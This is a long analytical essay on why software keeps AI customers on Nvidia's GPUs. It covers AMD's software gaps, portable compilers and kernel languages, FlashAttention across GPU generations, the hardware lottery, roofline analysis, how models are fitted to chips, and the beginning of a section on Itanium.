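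According to Shan and colleagues, programmers had combined both methods on Nvidia's GPUs since early 2024, while the first public instructions for doing so on AMD's appeared in January 2026. Each method now works on AMD's GPUs, but combinations often fail. A speed test would have missed all of the following faults. Until March 2026, switching on a further optimisation cut DeepSeek-R1's score on a set of school maths problems from over 95% to almost zero on one multi-machine setup. In another case, a kernel used memory without first clearing it, so the model wrote fluent text that was always wrong. AMD patched that fault in June, but accuracy was still around 80% with exactly 64 simultaneous requests, compared with 94% at every other load tested, and AMD declined to prioritise a fix.

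The surest protection is a blocking test, which keeps a proposed change out of vLLM until someone fixes the problem the test found. But a blocking test that runs only on Nvidia's GPUs doesn't protect AMD's users. AMD's engineers were working towards 90% of Nvidia's test coverage in vLLM by July 2026 when managers moved some of their test machines elsewhere, and coverage fell sharply. Kubernetes, the software that manages most clusters used for serving, had no nightly tests with AMD's own network cards. PyTorch's developers had added code for the MI455X, but the released versions did not use it, and no automated test covered it.

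SemiAnalysis is closely involved with AMD's software. It files more bug reports about the software than anyone else, contributes fixes, and advises AMD's managers. It also tries many new models on the day they come out, which is a harder test than most large buyers would set. A company that runs one model for months needs only one combination of methods to work, and can pay engineers to make sure it does. Meta did something like this for its recommendation models, and the MI350X matched the B200 in training them. The gaps in AMD's software hurt customers who change models often and have few engineers, so the *u* in the switching rule can differ greatly between buyers of the same chip.

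### How many people can write a fast kernel?

Counts of CUDA developers depend on who is included. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues put the number of developers outside Nvidia at 4 million. Nvidia's *20 Years of CUDA*, a notice for its 2026 developer conference, cites 6 million. The company's annual report gives over 7.5 million, but that figure covers users of CUDA and Nvidia's other software tools.

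These figures are weak evidence of how many people can write a fast kernel, since a developer may only call Nvidia's libraries. Chris Lattner, who heads the AI software company Modular, told Business Insider that chip software is a small field in which top engineers do most of the work, according to *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the article. For example, AMD's plans for the library that connects its GPUs across machines fill the second half of 2026, and Shan and colleagues report that five or six engineers are responsible for all of them.

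It is hard to say how long this work takes to learn, but even experts are slow at it. kathsucurry needed eight versions to bring one matrix multiplication kernel on one GPU close to the speed of Nvidia's library, even though matrix multiplication has more published advice than any other operation. Professionals spent several quarters on attention kernels for AMD's chips. But Zhang and colleagues wrote their rules for AMD's GPUs as instructions for AI agents, and report that this cut the time to develop a kernel to about a tenth. So at least some of the expertise consists of rules that one person can pass on to another.

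Much of an engineer's CUDA knowledge also applies to AMD GPUs, but some habits hurt performance. Kernels for the H100 and B200 often fetch data four to seven steps ahead, because those chips have a special unit for copying it. AMD's MI350X lacks such a unit, and Zhang and colleagues got the best results by fetching about two steps ahead.

In a speech recorded in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the company's gaming cards its greatest marketing campaign because they win over future programmers while their parents are still paying. The conference where he spoke had a thousand technical sessions. Nvidia also runs a training institute, works with hundreds of universities and donates machines to their laboratories. By contrast, in April 2025 AMD had essentially one person working full time with outside developers. It also paid AI software engineers much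 less than Nvidia did. Some engineers who had turned AMD down told SemiAnalysis that working there felt like porting features Nvidia's engineers had developed two years earlier.

As with David's typists, engineers learn CUDA because employers use it, and employers choose Nvidia partly because they can hire people who know it. But an employer needed a typist for each typewriter, whereas one good kernel can serve a million chips. Suppose a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing hires 100 kernel engineers at $1 million each. They would cost 1% of its budget and pay for themselves if they made its chips slightly more than 1% more productive. The company's difficulty would be finding 100 of them. A start-up that spends $10 million a year can afford perhaps one, and will probably rely on Nvidia's libraries.

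### Nvidia's explanation

Nvidia's managers say that customers stay because the chips, networks and software work better together. Huang argues that general-purpose processors no longer get much faster, so further gains have to come from fitting the whole system to particular applications, with a library for each. Because old GPUs remain compatible with new ones, Nvidia can keep improving their software, and a single improvement reaches millions of GPUs. As evidence, Huang said that cloud prices for GPUs of the A100's generation were rising about six years after their launch, though a general shortage of computing power would also raise prices. Ankit Patel, a vice-president at Nvidia, told Business Insider that AI agents and the growing use of finished models make this kind of optimisation even more valuable.

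The tests of 2024 support Nvidia on this point. Anyone who bought an H100 for training that year, rather than an MI300X with its public software, was not locked in, because the H100 was faster and better value, even though the MI300X was cheaper to own. Yet Nvidia counts the confidence that CUDA gives its customers among its "deepest moats" in its annual report, and Business Insider has reported on internal documents in which Amazon's staff called CUDA the main obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's own AI chips.

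Both explanations can be true, because some of CUDA's quality comes from its popularity. CUDA's millions of users find faults within days that might go unnoticed for months in ROCm, and researchers usually release new kernels for CUDA first. A rival can't simply buy these advantages. Captivity is only part of the problem, so a good translator isn't enough to solve it. HIP has existed for years, and AMD still had to rebuild the libraries, the tests and the links between them.

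Nvidia's willingness to help rivals has varied. At Nvidia's 2025 conference, its engineers told SemiAnalysis that they would not help AMD adapt RCCL to a coming redesign of NCCL, which is what Katz and Shapiro would expect of a firm with a large network. A year later, the Nvidia engineers who maintain NIXL, a library that moves data between serving machines, agreed to consider code for AMD's GPUs. They accepted it in June 2026, after AMD showed that it did not affect the code for Nvidia's GPUs. AMD could then stop maintaining its separate copy of the library.

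## Compilers and portable programming languages

AMD had to rebuild CUDA's libraries one after another because so many programs call them directly. If programs instead used a common layer between model and chip, and a compiler turned that layer into fast code for any chip, a new chipmaker would need little more than a compiler. *Retriever* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a similar case in which the C language helped the operating system Unix spread to many kinds of computer, since moving it to a new machine meant rewriting relatively little.

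### Counting the work

With M frameworks and N kinds of chip, connecting every framework directly to every chip takes M × N pieces of software. If each framework translates its programs into a shared intermediate form, and each chip has a compiler for that form, M + N pieces are enough. For three frameworks and six chips, that means 9 pieces instead of 18. The maker of a seventh chip has to write one compiler instead of three direct connections.

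This count leaves out the kernels. Suppose 20 operators are important enough that somebody writes a kernel by hand for each one on each chip. Frameworks can already share these kernels, so six chips need 120 of them with or without an intermediate form. The intermediate form therefore cuts the total only from 138 pieces of work to 129, though this is a rough guide because the pieces differ greatly in size. To remove lock-in, a compiler also has to produce kernels fast enough that hardly anyone needs to write them by hand.

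### OpenCL

Apple proposed OpenCL, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium that includes Nvidia, AMD and Intel, published it as a standard in 2008. Programmers write kernels in a dialect of C, and the chip maker's own compiler translates them. Programmers don't need to know the chip's instruction set, but they still divide the work among threads and decide what to keep in fast memory. The best choices differ from chip to chip, so a kernel that ran everywhere was often fast only on the chip its author had tuned it for.

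Nvidia supported OpenCL but put most of its effort into CUDA. In 2014 it released its neural-network library, cuDNN, for CUDA only, and the main frameworks adopted it. When Nvidia added tensor cores to its GPUs in 2017, CUDA had commands for them and the OpenCL standard did not. A researcher who already owned an Nvidia GPU would therefore have lost speed and libraries by choosing OpenCL, and would have had no immediate use for its portability. Apple, which originally developed OpenCL, deprecated it in 2018. Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mojo*, list five other portable standards and libraries for scientific computing, so CUDA's position isn't due to a shortage of alternatives.

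### Compilers for whole models

XLA, a compiler from Google, takes in all of a model's operators at once. It can fuse several of them, such as a multiplication, an addition and a rounding step, into one kernel, so the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. People who use XLA through JAX, Google's framework, write Python and don't have to think about threads or tiles. But XLA compiles for fixed matrix sizes, so inputs of a new length can force it to recompile. XLA is open source and other chip makers contribute to it, though Google has the most influence.

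TVM came from the University of Washington, and the Apache Software Foundation now hosts it. *TVM* (2018) describes a single set of compilation tools for many kinds of hardware that automates much of the optimisation experts used to do by hand. TVM searches many possible versions of a kernel for a fast one, but the search covers only the instructions and memory layouts that people have described to it. *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that TVM's users have to register new matrix instructions by hand to get the best speed, so each new tensor core design requires an expert again.

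MLIR is a kit for building compilers. It started at Google and is now part of LLVM, an open-source compiler project that no single company controls. With MLIR, compiler writers can define several intermediate forms of a program, from "multiply these matrices" down to something close to the chip's own instructions, and reuse each other's translations between them. A chip start-up can reuse the upper levels and write only the lowest. But MLIR doesn't make two companies' intermediate forms compatible, and somebody still has to add the knowledge of how to use a new chip well.

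### Languages for writing kernels

Triton, which OpenAI develops with contributions from chip makers, lets programmers write kernels in Python. They describe what should happen to one tile of a matrix, and the compiler assigns the numbers to threads and arranges the data in fast memory. Programmers still choose the tile size, or let an automatic tuner try many sizes. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code, so many researchers use Triton without knowing it. Wang and colleagues point out that experts cannot easily override how the compiler handles threads and memory.

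Wang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University and Microsoft Research, designed TileLang to give experts that control. Its users also write Python programs that operate on tiles, but they can specify which memory holds each tile and how to overlap copying with arithmetic. TileLang converts the program to TVM's intermediate form and then produces CUDA or HIP code. For matrix multiplication, it uses Nvidia's CUTLASS library or handwritten HIP code, so the portable program still depends on separate code for each chip.

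Mojo, a language from Lattner's company Modular, resembles Python and relies on MLIR. Programmers assign work to threads much as they do in CUDA, and they must set array sizes and memory layouts before compilation. However, the same source code runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

Modular had no chips of its own to favour. On 29 July 2026, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of the company and that Lattner would become an executive vice-president at Qualcomm. *Qualcomm Acquires AI Startup Modular To Challenge NVIDIA's Dominance* (Sweezy, 2026) gives the price as $3.9 billion in shares. Qualcomm makes AI chips, but Modular promises to remain open to all hardware makers. By Katz and Shapiro's logic, Qualcomm will keep that promise at least while it has few users in data centres.

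### FlashAttention on two generations of GPU

Attention uses one matrix multiplication to score every pair of tokens, exponentials to turn the scores into weights, and a second matrix multiplication to mix information from different tokens according to those weights. A text of 10,000 tokens has 100 million scores, which a simple program writes to the GPU's main memory and then reads back. FlashAttention, first published in 2022, works through the scores tile by tile in on-chip memory and never stores all of them at once.

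This idea suits any chip with a small, fast memory, but the kernels that implement it have not made full use of newer chips. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) report in *FlashAttention-3* that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed on the H100, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80–90%. FlashAttention-2 made little use of the H100's special unit for copying data, or of its tensor cores' ability to run while threads do other work. Shah and colleagues assigned some threads to fetching data and others to computing, and had two groups take turns, so that one calculated exponentials while the other used the tensor cores. Their version reached 75% of peak. According to Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025), in *HipKittens*, open-source attention kernels that fully used the H100 came out two years after the chip did.

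By then Nvidia was moving to the B200. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, in *FlashAttention-4*, describe what changed in each of the GPU's processing units.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per clock cycle | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per clock cycle | 16 | 16 |
| Rows a tensor core handles per instruction | 64 | 128 |
| Where the results go | Registers | A new "tensor memory" |

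For a tile of 128 by 128 scores, with 128 numbers describing each token, the two multiplications take 4 × 128³ operations, or 2,048 cycles on the H100 and 1,024 on the B200. The exponentials take 128² / 16 = 1,024 cycles on both. On the H100 they could run during the multiplications without adding any time, but on the B200 they take as long as the multiplications.

Zadouri and colleagues therefore calculate 10–25% of the exponentials on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits, using a polynomial approximation. Rounding to 16 bits hides nearly all of the error. A compiler can reorder a program's steps, but it would not normally replace a function with an approximation unless somebody had marked this as safe. With this and other changes, FlashAttention-4 reached 71% of the B200's peak.

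The older kernel could not run unchanged on the B200 either, because the chip does not support the H100's special matrix instructions, which PTX's compatibility between generations does not cover. Even chips of the same generation can differ. Nvidia's Blackwell gaming cards lack the B200's route through tensor memory, so kernels written for them cannot fully use the B200 (*MpFA*, 2026). The B300, a later Blackwell chip, calculates twice as many exponentials per cycle as the B200, which makes the polynomial less useful.

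According to a post about the new kernel, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, it runs the forward pass, which produces the model's output, 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. If attention takes 20% of a model's running time with the best kernel, a kernel that takes 2.7 times as long makes the whole run 34% longer. Few large buyers would accept that slowdown just to keep their code portable. Nvidia has built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which is now about as fast as the new kernel.

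Triton has since caught up on the B200, but with some loss of portability. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% over 24 test cases. They used TLX, an extension of Triton with low-level commands for particular hardware. Some of the gain comes from new mathematical shortcuts that would also work in other languages. The third author, Jay Shah, had worked on both FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, so the work still relied on an expert even with a better language.

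### What survives a move

The best-known measurement of portability is *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote. It tested more than 60 functions, both popular and obscure, from each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, running the frameworks' own tests on a T4, a small Nvidia GPU, and on a TPU v3.

On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. The 20 most popular functions did no better than the rest. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting took 948 milliseconds on the TPU and 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU. Only 3% of JAX's functions failed on the TPU, and 92% ran faster there than on the GPU. Google built JAX around XLA from the start, whereas PyTorch's developers added XLA support later, in a separate library.

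The slowdowns overstate how much speed a user would have lost. The tests were so short that compiling a function or moving data to the TPU could take far longer than the calculation, but a one-off delay of a second is negligible in a training run that lasts weeks. The failures are more informative, though they occurred with PyTorch 1.12, released in 2022, and so are weak evidence about PyTorch's support for TPUs today.

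More recent tests of moving code between Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs have had better results. Godoy and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ported four scientific programs to Mojo. On the two that spend most of their time reading and writing memory, Mojo reached 78–102% of CUDA's speed on Nvidia's H100 and matched HIP on AMD's MI300A. On a program that simulates how drug molecules bind to proteins, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, Mojo reached 59–82% of CUDA's speed but only 38% of HIP's, partly because it lacked an option for faster, less exact arithmetic.

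In the fourth program, from quantum chemistry, many threads update the same numbers. Mojo was over twice as fast as CUDA on small problems, about 56 times slower on the largest, and more than 100 times slower than HIP on AMD's chip. Godoy and colleagues' portability score averages these results to 0.92 out of a nominal 1, and they warn that it is misleading. A buyer can't tell from an average whether its own program will run slowly. Mojo's support for AMD's GPUs was only months old, so the worst figures may reflect faults Modular could fix.

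Engineers at IBM have made the best case for portable attention kernels. In *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025), they ran one unchanged Triton kernel on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250. It was broadly competitive with each chip's specialised attention library and used less than 2% as much code. Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues then developed a version for the serving engine vLLM, described in *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025). The first version ran at 19.7% of FlashAttention-3's speed on an H100, and the final version ran at 98.6–105.9%. vLLM now uses the final version by default on AMD's GPUs.

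Those percentages come from running a whole 8-billion-parameter model on one request at a time, so they are weak evidence of performance on busy servers, and including the parts of the model outside attention makes the difference between the two kernels look smaller. Reaching this performance also took considerable work on particular chips. Extensive tuning of the earlier kernel had taken nearly 24 hours for each type of GPU, so Ringlein and colleagues reduced the results of later tuning to a few simple rules for choosing tile sizes. Some of these rules check whether the GPU is from Nvidia or AMD, so part of the shared source code applies to only one company's chips.

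Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at AMD, found that fast kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs can both describe the work in tiles but need different schedules for their threads. FlashAttention-3's method, in which some threads only fetch data, reached about 80% of the best matrix multiplication speed on AMD's MI355X. On that chip, threads that only fetch data still occupy registers, the fastest memory, which leaves less room for the tiles. Hu and colleagues instead had pairs of thread groups alternate between fetching and computing, and matched the speed of kernels that AMD's experts had written in assembly language. Their matrix multiplication was up to three times as fast as Triton's, and their attention was up to twice as fast as Mojo's.

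### Reach at the three distances

Portable tools help most with a move to another GPU. Kernels written in Triton or TileLang can run on AMD's chips with few changes, and compiled code is often good enough for a model's simpler layers. vLLM already uses PyTorch's compiler for those layers and needs a choice of specialised libraries only for attention. In the switching rule, this lowers the porting cost *F*, since engineers can concentrate on a few important kernels. It has a smaller effect on *u*, the share of the chip's advantage that software realises, until they finish those kernels. Nvidia's customers wait for new kernels too, so only the extra delay puts a challenger at a disadvantage.

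The choice of framework matters more for a TPU or another accelerator that is organised differently from a GPU. XLA can compile a JAX model for such a chip with few changes to the model. Developers of a PyTorch model with many Triton kernels written for GPUs have to replace those kernels, and they depend on how well the chip's maker supports PyTorch. The M + N saving is therefore largest for people who chose a portable framework before they had a reason to switch hardware.

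The maker of a photonic or analog processor can also connect it to XLA or build a compiler for it with MLIR, and the compiler can then send it matrix multiplications as it would to any other chip. But compilers are designed for chips that do the arithmetic as specified. Even on the TPU, about a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures that Mince and colleagues found arose because its numbers were less precise than the tests required. An analog device adds noise to the result of every multiplication, and a compiler cannot remove it.

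## How AI models are fitted to GPUs

A compiler can translate a model's operators for a new chip, but it does not change the model's design, which researchers usually chose with GPUs in mind. A new chip may therefore run today's models badly even with excellent software. Researchers may also have abandoned ideas that would have suited the new chip because those ideas ran slowly on the chips available at the time.

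### Hooker's argument

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that tools have had a disproportionate influence on which ideas in AI research succeed. She reasons that an idea needs several things to go right at once, so a good one can fail because a single tool is missing. For example, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

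Hooker adds that AI researchers have little influence over hardware. Designing a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million, by a 2019 estimate, so researchers look for ideas that run well on existing machines. Chip makers can make money only if a use for a chip lasts more than about three years, so they design for models that already sell. The more they specialise a chip for those models, the more speed an unusual idea loses on it. Hooker concludes that some good ideas fail for lack of suitable hardware, and that the gap between favoured and unfavoured ideas is growing.

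Neural networks are the main historical case. By 1989, researchers had worked out most of the algorithms behind modern image recognition, but deep networks took about three decades to win wide acceptance. CPUs were slow at multiplying matrices, and many special AI machines of the 1980s were built for logic programs. The popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic better than neural networks. This changed when researchers began to train networks on GPUs made for video games. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Neural networks also needed large collections of labelled images, but a difference of that size makes it hard to deny that hardware mattered.

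Hooker's more recent case is capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design in which small groups of neurons combine their predictions to identify larger objects. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that the new operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Compilers of the time could not reliably close the gap. Even for an ordinary image operation, one hour of automatic search produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. The best workaround for capsules was to build them from existing PyTorch and TensorFlow operators, which meant moving about a hundred times more data than necessary.

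### Good ideas that lost, and bad ones

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Running slowly on a GPU is not evidence that an idea is good, and almost anyone whose idea fails can blame the hardware lottery. For example, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the success of transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, to how well they fit GPUs. It presents its own design as a bet on future "Causal Hardware".

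Neural networks proved useful once suitable chips existed. Their success doesn't show whether ideas that still lack suitable chips would work, and anyone who reasons from famous successes will overlook ideas that failed even with better hardware.

Researchers learn more about an idea when they measure its results separately from its speed. Suppose a new design reaches the same accuracy as a transformer with a third of the arithmetic, but a GPU performs that arithmetic eight times less efficiently. Training then takes 2.7 times as long, and most researchers will drop the design, although it would train three times as fast as the transformer on a chip that handled both equally well. If the new design needed more arithmetic than the transformer, it would be slower even on that chip.

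Results from small models often fail to hold for large ones, and testing a large model requires fast kernels, which unusual ideas lack. Capsule networks stalled at this point, after early successes on small images such as handwritten digits. Barham and Isard's measurements therefore show that the hardware lottery made capsules hard to test, but not that capsules were better than ordinary networks.

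A clearer case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. GPUs that train a model together can exchange results faster if each number takes fewer bits. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a format called LogFMT, which stores the logarithm of each number. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, 8-bit LogFMT gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. But the GPUs were slow at the logarithms and exponentials needed for conversion, which could add 50–100% to the communication overhead, so DeepSeek dropped the format. The chip's limits did keep a better format out of use, at least at the scale DeepSeek tested, but the loss was some efficiency in one part of training, far less than a breakthrough.

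### The roofline model

Whether an idea suits a chip depends largely on how much arithmetic it does for each byte it fetches from memory. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson turned this into a simple formula in 2009, the roofline model:

speed ≤ min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

*P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can move to or from memory per second), and *I* is the number of operations the program performs per byte moved. On a graph of speed against *I*, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roof.

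Nvidia's B200 can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations and move 8 trillion bytes to or from memory each second. A program must therefore perform at least 281 operations per byte moved to use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity. If it performs fewer, memory bandwidth limits its speed.

If a layer multiplies each token by a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, at two bytes per weight, the matrix occupies 34 megabytes. To process a single token, the chip fetches each weight for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. When it processes more tokens together, it can use each weight many times per fetch.

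| Job on a B200 | Operations per byte | Highest possible speed (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists of numbers | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.06% |
| The layer, 1 token | 1 | 8 | 0.4% |
| The layer, 32 tokens | 32 | 252 | 11% |
| The layer, 326 tokens | 281 | 2,250 | 100% |
| The layer, 4,096 tokens | 1,365 | 2,250 | 100% |

A model design suits a GPU if it lets the chip process hundreds of tokens with the same weights at once.

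### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before transformers appeared in 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks. These read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary, *h*, which they update at each step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*W* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *U* *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the new token, *W* and *U* are matrices of weights, and *f* is a simple function. The chip cannot start on the tenth token until it has the summary of the first nine. If it trains on 32 texts of 4,096 tokens each, it must multiply by *W* 4,096 times in a row, with only 32 summaries each time. According to the table, that uses at most 11% of a B200. A transformer needs no running summary, and the whole text is available during training, so each layer can process all 131,072 tokens together and reach the flat part of the roof.

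The comparison is a little unfair to recurrent networks, because the chip can multiply all the tokens by *U* in advance and can keep *W* in on-chip memory if *W* is small. Transformers also have an advantage unrelated to speed, because attention can look up any earlier token directly, while a recurrent network has to fit everything it has read into its summary. It is therefore hard to say how much GPUs contributed to transformers replacing recurrent networks.

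A transformer can process all the tokens of a text in parallel during training, but it has to write new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each one, the chip also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes 516 kilobytes per token, or 52 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A B200 would need about 6.5 milliseconds to read that much data. DeepSeek redesigned attention to store a compressed version of the cache. This cut the cache of DeepSeek-V3, its large model from the end of 2024, to 70 kilobytes per token, which a B200 could read in 0.9 milliseconds for a conversation of the same length.

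A smaller cache helps on almost any chip with limited memory bandwidth, so designing a model for a GPU does not always tie it to GPUs. Researchers have also reworked recurrent networks to suit GPUs. One of these, Mamba-2, has steps simple enough for a GPU to calculate in blocks with matrix multiplications. Zhao and colleagues mention it as a possible alternative to attention for very long texts.

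### Widths, experts and number formats

Other choices fit particular chips more closely. A kernel that works in tiles 128 columns wide needs 32 tiles to cover a matrix with 4,096 columns and 33 to cover one with 4,097, and almost all the work on the last tile is wasted. The number of tiles also matters. The B200 has 148 processing units, so if each handles one tile at a time, 149 tiles take as long as 296. Model designers therefore tend to choose widths that are multiples of 64 or 128, and kernel writers look for ways to split the leftover work.

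DeepSeek fitted its V3 model to the network connecting its GPUs. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. In practice, data moved at about 160 gigabytes a second between GPUs in the same machine and 40 between machines. The model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, and DeepSeek placed 32 experts on each of eight machines. A token has to cross the slow network once for each machine it visits, and the faster links can then pass it to the right GPUs. If the model chose experts at random, a token would visit 5.3 machines on average. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines, which cuts traffic on the slow network by roughly a quarter or more but prevents some combinations of experts.

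*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed that limit from its next major model after redesigning how the GPUs share the work. Better software can therefore undo a compromise that engineers made for the hardware. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) compares 1,942 designs for models that run on users' own devices and finds that the best number of experts also depends on the chip.

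Number formats tie a model more closely to its GPU. Halving the bits in each number halves memory traffic and often doubles the speed of arithmetic. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers in V3 its own scale, a factor that multiplies the whole group. In tests on two earlier models, this kept the loss of accuracy below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. The H800's tensor cores could not apply the scales, so the GPU had to keep moving partial results to its ordinary arithmetic circuits.

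DeepSeek-V4 stores the weights of its experts in 4 bits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit numbers, but AMD's older MI250 does not. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), which describes getting the smaller version of the model to run on MI250s, lists unpacking and rescaling the weights among the main sources of overhead. The 4-bit formats also differ between chip makers. Nvidia's format has one scale for every 16 numbers, while Huawei's HiFloat4 has a main scale for every 64, because the circuits in Huawei's Ascend chips multiply 64 pairs of numbers at a time. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that one such circuit can process a whole HiFloat4 group at once, but would have to handle four groups in Nvidia's format, though the researchers did not measure speed or power. A developer who trains a model in one of these formats may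 have to convert it and recheck its accuracy before it runs well on the other company's chips.

### Meta's models on AMD's MI350X

Meta has instead fitted its recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, to a challenger's chip, the MI350X. Zhang and colleagues report in their October 2026 study of Meta's translation of CUDA code that the company trains these models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs. The chip's roofline is almost the same as the B200's, with a corner at 288 operations per byte instead of 281. Its main advantage is its larger memory, 288 gigabytes to the B200's 180.

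Meta's engineers used the extra memory in several ways. They trained on more examples at a time, which gives the chip more arithmetic per byte and spreads the time spent starting each kernel over more work. A model that suggests friends ran 26% faster with twice as many examples and 51% faster with six times as many. The engineers also avoided recalculating intermediate results. Training runs through a model forwards and then backwards, and the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. If these do not fit in memory, the program discards many of them and computes them again. In a test with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, the MI350X could keep them all and processed 96.4 examples a second, compared with 71.5 on the B200, which could not. On another model, the engineers gained over 10% by moving large tables of data about users and posts from the host computer's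 memory to the GPU's.

Zhang and colleagues report an overall gain of 20% from redesigning models and training around the larger memory. The gain was 26% for a model that ranks posts in a feed. With both the redesign and faster kernels, that model ran 1.5 times as fast as the version Meta had ported directly.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the two chips on ten models that Meta uses, with equal numbers of GPUs and equal batch sizes. The MI350X averaged 101.2% of the B200's speed (geometric mean). The results ranged from 82% to 130%, and the B200 was faster on six models. Equal batches understate the benefit of the MI350X's larger memory. When they let the MI350X use bigger batches, one model went from 94% to 110% of the B200's speed and two others gained three or four percentage points.

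The result is good evidence that a very large buyer can make a second company's GPU competitive, but weaker evidence about the chips themselves. Meta runs its MI350Xs at 1,000 watts but limits its B200s, which normally run at the same power, to 750 watts so that it can cool them with air. The B200 still does more work per watt, and Zhang and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the MI350X costs less overall. They have also trained large language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but leave a detailed analysis of the results for later.

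Fitting a model to the MI350X can also give a company a new reason to stay with AMD. Meta used some of the spare memory to enlarge its feed-ranking model from 8 attention layers to 20, which improved its predictions by 0.11% on Meta's measure. Zhang and colleagues say improvements of about this size usually take months. The larger model fits in the MI350X's memory but would need additional GPUs if Meta used B200s.

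### Hardware follows models too

Models also influence chip design. Hooker predicted in 2020 that chip makers would add support for popular ways of compressing neural networks, and they have added some. Blackwell's tensor cores can apply scales to small groups of numbers, as Zhao and colleagues wanted, although Nvidia had announced the chip before DeepSeek released V3. The B300 computes exponentials faster, which helps with attention. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives the example of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Google's TPUs support and that developed alongside machine learning software.

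This makes the hardware lottery depend less on luck, but it does little to help ideas that have already lost. Chip makers design for the models that people use, which are the ones that suit existing chips. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind call this feedback loop virtuous for anyone who believes in the current approach, but vicious if it hides a better one. Chips also lag behind models, because they take years to design and developers change their models every few months.

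Since nearly all large language models are transformers, makers of new chips have one main architecture to support instead of dozens. When DeepSeek released V4, the serving engine SGLang could already run it on several kinds of Nvidia GPU, on AMD's GPUs and on NPUs, another kind of AI accelerator, according to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang. Transformers do change, and V4's new forms of attention, new connections between layers and 4-bit experts all needed kernels, but most of the arithmetic was still matrix multiplication.

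A single target helps most if the new chip has roughly the same balance of arithmetic and memory as a GPU. A photonic processor with ten times the B200's arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth would run the layer in the table 4.9 times as fast as the B200 with 4,096 tokens, but no faster with 32. Developers could redesign their models to do more arithmetic per byte, but they would have little reason to start before they could buy the processor in quantity. A brain-inspired chip that saves energy by skipping inactive neurons would be at a greater disadvantage, because there is almost nothing to skip in a dense matrix multiplication.

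## Strong processors that lacked software

Since the 1980s, several companies have sold processors with much better specifications than ordinary chips, and later had to withdraw them. Most of these processors were late, expensive or soon overtaken, so the software problems that engineers often blame may have mattered less than people remember.

### Itanium

Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) designed Itanium to replace x86, the instruction set of nearly all PCs. HP began the research in 1989, and in 1993 its new design ran more than twice as fast as a conventional one in simulation.

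A processor can carry out several instructions at once if none of them depends on another's result. Conventional processors search for such instructions while the program runs, using circuits that look ahead over dozens of instructions. *EPIC*, by Schlansker and Rau, presents a design from HP as a possible successor to this approach. In HP's design, the compiler finds the parallel instructions before the program runs and marks them in the program. The chip can then be simpler and, its designers hoped, carry out more instructions at once.

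Itanium can start six instructions per clock cycle, so the compiler has six slots to fill. Suppose a program fetches a number from memory, adds 1 to it, and then multiplies two unrelated numbers. The fetch takes one cycle if the number is in the nearest cache but can take hundreds if it is in main memory, and the compiler can't determine in advance which will happen. Itanium runs instructions in order, so if the number has not arrived when the chip reaches the addition, the multiplication has to wait too. A conventional chip would do the multiplication in the meantime.

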